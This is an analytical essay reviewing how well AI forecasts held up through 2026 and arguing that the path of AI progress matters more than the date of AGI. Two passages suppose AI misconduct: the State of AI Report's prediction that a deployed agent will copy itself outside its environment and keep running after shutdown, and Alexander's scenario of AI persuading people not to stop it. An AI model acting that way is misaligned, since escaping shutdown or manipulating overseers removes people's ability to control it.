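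AI researchers' early forecasts were good. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, asked them when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers several years later and judged them "just right" overall. AI began writing high-school essays in 2022, four years before the survey's forecast of 2026, but it had not yet mastered folding laundry or the video game *Angry Birds*.

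In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, researchers gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, writing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model. AI can probably do the last of these already, since Conitzer's AI trained a small language model from scratch after a single prompt. If so, the milestone arrived about two years before the median forecast, which is a small error, if it is one at all.

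According to Todd, the median forecast in the December 2024 survey was that AI would first solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them.

The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians want to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system produced a proof that it could. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. It took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and to check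 it. The proof relies on an outside force pushing the fluid. Clay's official problem statement allows this, but most people who refer to the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without a force.

Experts have not yet fully verified the proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a study by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found a step where the Lean code proves a weaker statement than the one in OpenAI's paper. A computer has checked the Lean code, but that doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

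The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

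The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a better-verified case. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. They confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and that the proof works. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no person yet fully understands the proof, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, so his result is weaker evidence than OpenAI's of what AI can do by itself.

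The researchers' median date of 2054 is hard to defend unless both proofs fail or the Riemann proof doesn't count as AI's work. Even if mathematicians take until 2029 to accept the Navier–Stokes result, that date will have been 25 years too late. Few others did better. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

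### Panels and the AI Digest survey

Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and has published his own forecasts alongside its results. He expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and he was more optimistic than most panellists. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He did better on the 80% time horizon, which he expected to reach six hours by the end of 2026. He thinks progress is on course for that.

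He gives two reasons for his errors, which may also apply to other panellists. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles at a steady rate, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, although the second rise is five times larger in percentage points.

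The new proofs are also relevant to the panel's question about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems, on which the experts sharply disagreed. If the institute counts the Riemann proof, someone who answered 81% will lose 0.04 points under the Brier score, and someone who answered 30% will lose 0.49.

The AI Digest participants made more balanced errors. Their forecast for SWE-bench was too high, while their forecasts for everyday computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62% against 82%) were too low. They were almost exactly right on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems.

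Their forecasts were worse for AI's effects outside the tests. They expected the three companies' revenue to reach little more than half of its actual level. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. One participant somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue, and wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

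### Company leaders: late or wrong?

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 11 predictions on its list. Four of those had missed, and the fifth, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. This one-in-five success rate is a poor guide to how often such predictions come true, because the site aims to record the most prominent ones. It also relies partly on AI models to check its verdicts.

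Amodei's forecast seems to have been too early. AI did not write 90% of code by the end of 2025, but the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output by July 2026 suggests he was right about the direction. How far off he was depends on whose code is counted, since programmers at an AI company probably adopt new tools well before those at a bank.

Altman was right about one profession, programming. Coding agents spread quickly in 2025, and by September Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year. The AI Futures Project notes that general-purpose agents, such as one that OpenAI showed booking a trip, struggled to attract users that year. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks across the economy at the end of 2025. That was more than the 4% most panellists had expected, but still far from a workforce of agents.

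Musk's prediction is harder to classify because he gave no test for "smarter than any single human", so nobody can tell whether he was one year too early or many. Recent models do better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

AI Forecast Ledger grades one other forecast as a miss, for getting the direction of job numbers wrong. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States instead rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The site grades Hinton on that number, although his claim was about AI's ability. Even if AI had read scans better than people by 2021, hospitals might have needed just as many radiologists.

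Todd concludes that developments company leaders expected within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. The leaders' forecasts were too early, but they were often closer than those of the superforecasters, which were too late.

### The grade for *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project scores each measurable prediction with a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and in the scenario leading valuations reached $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached that value in about October, so the rise took six months instead of two, which gives a pace multiplier of roughly a third.

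The group averages the multipliers within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then combines the categories. This gives 58% to 66%, depending on whether it uses means or medians, and the group reports about 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would give a much higher result, 75% or 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted, and the group reasonably did not want one topic to dominate the grade.

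Two other scores depend heavily on judgment. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a scenario-speed curve from the forecasting group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally displayed, which contained an error. Research uplift scored 17%. One of the graders explained on the site Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, not because uplift had grown so slowly.

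In *AI 2027*, coding is fully automated about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), until late 2027, and superintelligence would follow by mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved the period from automated coding to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grade later rose. Todd cites the group's August 2026 update, which put the pace at 70% to 90%. At 80%, coding would be automated in mid-2027. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the group's November update under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

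The latest measurements are still mixed. The scenario had research uplift reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026, and METR's assessment of Anthropic implies about 1.7. The scenario-speed curve for time horizons reaches about three working weeks at 80% success by the end of 2026. METR's newest reported figure is about one working week, at an unstated success rate. If that figure is for 80% success, progress is about six months behind the scenario, assuming time horizons double every four months. If it is for 50%, the delay is more than a year.

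The forecasters graded their own predictions, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. They do publish every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, and they admit that some of their successes were easy and that they made clear mistakes. For example, they imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors and now put the lead at zero to two months.

Kokotajlo also made an earlier forecast, in a 2021 post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In the Astral Codex Ten post announcing *AI 2027*, Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, judged the 2021 forecast remarkably accurate, with a few exceptions. AI beat people at the board game *Diplomacy* in late 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not come.

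### Was nearly everyone too slow?

Todd found that, over the 18 months he reviewed, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

His evidence is strongest for mathematics, coding and revenue. The first two are areas where a computer can check the answers and where AI has improved most. The questions also overlap, because a model that is better at reasoning will raise scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro as well as time horizons. Panellists who underestimated the next generation of models were therefore bound to be too low on all three, so the three misses amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

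The AI Digest survey is a useful check because different people chose and answered its questions. Some of its benchmark forecasts were too high and others too low, which counts against the claim that "almost everyone" underestimated AI. But the organisers recruited participants mainly through social media and their own newsletter, and half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030. This already optimistic group made fairly accurate forecasts, while the more cautious panel underestimated progress, which fits Todd's view that most people underestimated AI.

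Economic effects give less support. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right not to expect large changes in GDP or employment by now. Revenue was the one measure of use that grew faster than nearly all the forecasts, but Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion a year for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic. Revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, but it doesn't measure how much of their work AI can take over.

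Even a perfect forecasting record over 18 months would not rule out AGI arriving in 2035. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast 2025 about equally well. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect AI to improve quickly on tests and still expect HLMI late, because they think tests are a poor measure of how much progress is still needed. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree in this way. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away.

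Researchers who were wrong about one milestone are not necessarily as wrong about another. Their mathematics forecast implied a wait of about 29 years, but the first claimed solution came in less than two, about 6% of that time. If their HLMI forecast of 2042 were wrong by the same proportion, HLMI would have arrived around the start of 2026. It did not, so researchers misjudged mathematics far more than they misjudged AI as a whole.

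Todd's finding about company leaders is also hard to extend to longer forecasts. Over periods of about six months, their predictions took one to three times as long to come true as they had said. In January 2026, Amodei predicted powerful AI in two years, so the same range would put it between January 2028 and January 2032. That is earlier than 2035, the usual estimate from outside the companies, but nobody has shown that the leaders' errors stay proportional over longer periods, or that powerful AI will follow the same pattern as coding tools.

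The record is still good evidence against assuming that the slower trend of the early 2020s will return. A panellist who chose a late AGI date partly because they expected FrontierMath scores below 32% this year should now move that date earlier. The mathematics results give much less reason to change a late date based on doubts about robots, unwritten knowledge or learning on the job.

### Seventy years of failed predictions

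Experts have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s and have so far always been wrong, which is the best argument against relying on recent successes. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, about 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Both men knew as much about AI as anyone at the time and, like today's forecasters, had seen several years of impressive progress.

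For the foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) studied earlier periods of optimism about AI and asked whether past errors should change present forecasts. A simple count of failures is misleading because, until AGI arrives, every AGI forecast whose date has passed will have failed, whether AGI is a month or a century away. A prediction of AGI by 1985 already counts as a failure, but a prediction for 2050 cannot be judged yet, even if it turns out to be 20 years too late.

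Early researchers generalised from a few successes in chess and logic to all of human thought, and the remaining problems turned out to be much harder. Anyone who argues from solved mathematics problems to AGI within two years is making a similar leap, although modern forecasters do have decades of measurements and systems that already do a wide range of tasks. Simon's chess prediction also shows that an expert can be right that something will happen and still be wrong about the date by almost three decades.

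### "AGI 2027"

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with predictions for the following year and grades the previous set. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions since 2018. One of the nine new predictions consists entirely of "AGI 2027."

The 2027 prediction comes with no definition of AGI, no probability and no method for deciding whether it has come true. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI already existed, so by their standard the prediction could count as correct before 2027 began. If AGI means HLMI, existing systems don't qualify because they can't do every physical task. It is also unclear whether AGI has to appear during 2027 or only exist by the end of it. No result in 2027 could conclusively disprove this prediction, although the State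 of AI Report (2026) describes its predictions as "falsifiable".

Other predictions on the list are much easier to check. One is that a deployed AI agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep running after someone shuts down the original. It's clear what evidence to look for, though people might argue about a borderline case. But even precise wording doesn't guarantee strict grading. In 2023 the report predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the Billboard top ten or Spotify's top hits of 2024. It counted this prediction as correct, citing an earlier AI song and another that reached number 27 in Germany.

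Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 was also loosely worded. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made it possible to check by defining powerful AI more exactly and describing the progress that would have to come first. The post gives the forecast around a 6% chance of coming true, which readers can compare with the outcome once the date passes.

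## Whether the path matters more than the date

A vague forecast such as "AGI 2027" does little harm if people need to plan for something other than the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues take roughly that view, and want policymakers to ask how to prepare for a range of possible AI futures instead of asking when AGI will arrive.

The claim is that, for most decisions, the year AI crosses a threshold called AGI matters less than the path it takes. The path includes how fast AI progresses, the order in which abilities arrive, and how much warning people have between seeing one ability and having to cope with the next.

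### An arbitrary threshold

Todd argues that any line between AGI and earlier AI is arbitrary, and that whether AI can speed up AI research matters more. AI could do this without being AGI, so the largest changes could begin before AI meets most definitions of AGI.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University go further in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They write that a company's declaration that it had built AGI would not be "an actionable event", because it would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans. They contrast building AGI with the Manhattan Project, whose success was unmistakable and had immediate effects. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

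They also object to definitions based on economic value, such as OpenAI's, because these depend on what people allow AI to do. However capable an AI system is, it can't replace medical researchers if society won't let it run large experiments on patients. On this view, people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

The philosopher Toby Ord defends the concept of AGI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He compares it to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers who see the cloud ahead can plan to rope themselves together inside it, although no single step takes them into it. Similarly, a rough date for AGI is useful for early planning but less useful once AGI is close. Ord sets the bar for AGI above current systems but accepts that it is debatable whether they already count.

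Some dangers don't depend on whether a model counts as AGI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if no company sells it.

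The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. If AI becomes good at designing pathogens before developing vaccines, the period in between is dangerous whatever the date of AGI. In the Astral Codex Ten post that gives his AGI dates, Alexander also considers when people would lose any plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He thinks this could happen early if AI first became superhuman at persuasion and talked people out of stopping it.

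### The gap between ability and use

Effects on the wider economy may come well after AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to take decades, as the effects of electricity, computing and the internet did. Companies first have to build useful products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to settle the rules.

Alexander expects a shorter delay. He gives even odds that the gap between ability and use will be less than ten years, and a 25% chance that it will be less than three. He says that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, and that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage. AGI could also do much of the installation itself, including IT work and staff training. He thinks regulation is the main reason it might take longer, though he puts the regulatory delay for Waymo's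 self-driving cars at only about five years.

Adoption so far fits either view. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But asking a chatbot a question is far easier than delegating work to it, and AI assisted with only a small share of work tasks at the end of 2025.

AI could keep improving even during a long delay. Alexander gives even odds that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of AGI. Since that is shorter than his median for widespread use, he expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. A government that waited for job losses before taking AGI seriously could then have to deal with much more capable AI.

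The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI research. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra describes Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits the pace of AI. For example, developers of a self-driving car must wait for it to meet real problems on the road, and people may not want to be the test subjects. An AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't need to wait for customers, though it must still wait for its experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit, but accept that they could be wrong and call for early warning systems. They add that AGI could arrive long before such self-improvement, or after it.

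### A worked example of warning time

Research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, gives a simple way to compare paths. If uplift minus one doubles every D months, the time it takes to rise from 2 to 10 is:

warning time = D × log₂((10 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 3.17 × D

Whatever the starting year, this comes to 16 months if D is five months, or five years and three months if D is 20 months.

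| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of uplift minus one | 5 months | 20 months |
| Uplift reaches 2 | January 2032 | January 2027 |
| Uplift reaches 10 | April 2033 | April 2032 |
| Warning time | 16 months | 5 years 3 months |

The fast path reaches an uplift of 10 a year later than the slow path but gives about a quarter as much warning. If a government starts drafting a law when uplift reaches 2, and the law takes effect two years later, uplift will by then be 3.3 on the slow path. On the fast path, it will have passed 10 eight months before the law takes effect.

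A government that began in December 2026, without waiting for a signal, would have a year longer on the fast path. Warning time therefore matters most to people who won't act until they see evidence, while the date matters more to those willing to act on a forecast. Most governments probably wait for evidence, so the path matters more in practice.

Fast progress also makes infrequent monitoring less useful. If uplift is 2 at one annual review, it will be 2.5 at the next on the slow path and 6.3 on the fast one. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two updates that autumn because AI was advancing too quickly for a yearly report. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several indicators in real time and reconsidering plans when AI reaches certain milestones, such as completing multi-week software projects by itself. METR's latest reported time horizon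 is about one working week, so it could reach two working weeks in early 2027 if it doubles every four months.

But warnings are useful only if people respond to them. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to last for years without any dramatic change in policy. They advise against triggers that automatically set off a response, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully predict. This keeps governments flexible but also lets them keep postponing a decision.

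### Decisions that depend on the date

The best argument for caring about the date is that many preparations take a fixed time. At the end of 2026, the start of 2028 is about a year away and the start of 2035 about eight. Projects begun then that take between about one and eight years, including many laws, power plants, training programmes and research projects, would be ready by 2035 but not by 2028. The difference between the two dates doesn't affect whether a six-month project or a ten-year project is ready in time, since the first would be finished before both dates and the second after both.

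Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a related point in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Predicting human-level AI before 2050 was once a bold claim that needed defending. She cites a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue that the chance by 2036 was more than 10%. As Ord summarises her essay, "short" timelines used to mean 10 to 20 years, which many people now call "long". Someone who expects AGI in 2035 therefore has little reason to put off work that takes a decade, though Toner's argument doesn't show which of the shorter projects to choose.

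Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timing. The last row of the table comes from Ord.

| Decision | When to act | Does the date matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Build government expertise and the capacity to test AI | Now | Little |
| Fund AI research, infrastructure and education | Continuously | Little |
| Apply security measures | When AI shows a dangerous ability | Little, if testing is already in place |
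| Pay for retraining and unemployment support | When jobs or wages change | Yes, because the systems take years to build |
| Impose strict safety rules in the near term | Now, if AGI is close | Yes |
| Start a research field, a PhD or a book | Now, if AGI is far enough away | Yes |

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan, write and publish it. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at one in five. He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific progress. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the book's expected value is 80% of its full value. The book is still the better choice if its full value is more than 1.25 times (1 / 0.8) that of a quick alternative. For someone who puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 50%,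 the book must be worth twice as much as the alternative.

The date also affects which plans make sense. Ord expects 2028 to resemble the present, probably with the same American president and leading companies. By 2035 there may have been two more presidential elections, a crash in AI companies' share prices or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Taiwan makes most of the West's advanced chips. A plan that relies on persuading today's leaders makes much more sense if AGI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2035.

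In a discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replies that most people working on AI risk should still concentrate on early dates. The commenter thinks this work has more influence because less will have changed by then, and that it usually remains useful if AI arrives later. Work aimed at late dates seems less useful if AI arrives early. This is a good argument for safety tests, which people will need in either case, but a weaker one for founding a research field, which nobody can do in a few months.

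Sarma and colleagues also write that the difference between AGI in 2027 and 2030 has "limited operational consequence". That is hard to reconcile with their warning that many of their recommended preparations may not be ready in time if AGI arrives that early. In those three years, a government could turn a plan for a testing agency into a working one. Their claim is more convincing when applied to the decision to start preparing, which makes sense for either date.

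### Altering the path

People can change the path as well as prepare for it. Amodei tried to change it in September 2026 by calling for an extra year or two, and AI company employees made their own appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

The timing of a delay matters as much as its length. A year added between an uplift of 2 and an uplift of 10 would lengthen the warning time by three-quarters on the fast path, but by less than a fifth on the slow one. If the year were added before uplift reached 2, both dates would come a year later and the warning time would stay the same. That would help people who are already preparing, but not those waiting for clear evidence.

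When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in summer 2026, other models took up most of the computing power this freed. The net reduction in computing use over the following week was only about 9% of what Astra-class models had been using. Restricting one model can make that model safer without giving the world much more time. To gain more time, a company would have to reduce its total research, and its competitors would have to do the same.

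Opponents of a slowdown can cite the harms that Sarma and colleagues list in arguing against planning too heavily for early AGI. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back useful applications and prevent inventions that nobody can count. A country that stops and starts its AI research also risks falling behind its rivals. These harms are real but hard to measure, and they are smaller for a brief, shared slowdown than for permanent rules in a single country.

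Kapoor and Narayanan give a reason to worry less about rivals. If AI takes decades to spread through an economy, a lead of a few months in building it gives little advantage. By the same reasoning, an extra year before AGI would do little to help workers adjust, because most of the adjustment would come afterwards. The case for a slowdown is therefore strongest for dangers that don't depend on widespread use, such as biological weapons or a loss of control over AI research.

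Talk of a fixed date can hide these choices. The AI Now Institute argues in *The AGI Mythology* that the promise of imminent AGI helps make the current course of AI seem inevitable. It considers that course hard to contest but thinks people should try.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

Because people can slow AI down, a forecast of what is technically feasible differs from a forecast of what will happen. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are of the first kind. To turn one into a plain forecast, a reader has to add the chance of a slowdown, s:

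P(AGI by a date) = (1 − s) × P(AGI by then without a slowdown) + s × P(AGI by then with one)

Suppose a reader accepts 50%, the middle of the group's range, as the chance of AGI before 2028 without a serious slowdown. If the reader thinks a slowdown is 40% likely and would cut that chance to 20%, their overall forecast is 38% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%). This is 12 points below the forecasters' figure, even though the reader and the forecasters agree about the technology.

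Conditional forecasts are also more useful for making decisions. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't much help a government judge whether any particular policy would change that chance. Two forecasts, one with the policy and one without, would show how much difference forecasters expect the policy to make. But events can test only one of the two. If companies slow down in 2027, nobody will learn whether AGI would otherwise have arrived that year.

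Forecasts can also influence events. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said that his prediction about the growth of computer chips became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. A forecast of early AGI could similarly speed up its arrival by attracting money and talent. But governments that believed the forecast might be frightened into slowing development, which could make it wrong.

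### Planning for several paths

Scenario planning lets people prepare without settling on one forecast. Planners identify the main uncertainties, describe a few futures in which these turn out differently, and check how each policy would perform in all of them. The UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes the aim as finding a "resilient course of action" and stresses that scenarios are not predictions.

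Bengio and colleagues consider three paths for AI progress up to 2030 plausible and do not choose between them. Progress could slow or plateau, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

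Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Their paper has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, with variations on each. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. It treats adoption, job losses and cooperation between countries as separate uncertainties, so the same technical progress can lead to different outcomes for society. In its slowest group, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030.

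Being able to test new models would be useful in all of these futures. If progress stalled, governments could still use the tests to check systems already on sale, and if progress accelerated, the tests would provide some of the first warnings. A large retraining programme is a less certain investment. It could help if jobs disappeared gradually, but might do little if AI took over many kinds of office work at once and left few new jobs to train for.

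Scenarios usually come without probabilities, so a minister who is shown five plausible futures may plan only for the most convenient one. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Planning only for the most likely case isn't much safer. Ord reads a forecast that Kokotajlo made before his latest revisions as giving transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The next term was the most likely, but a plan that worked only for that term would have had a 65% chance of failing.
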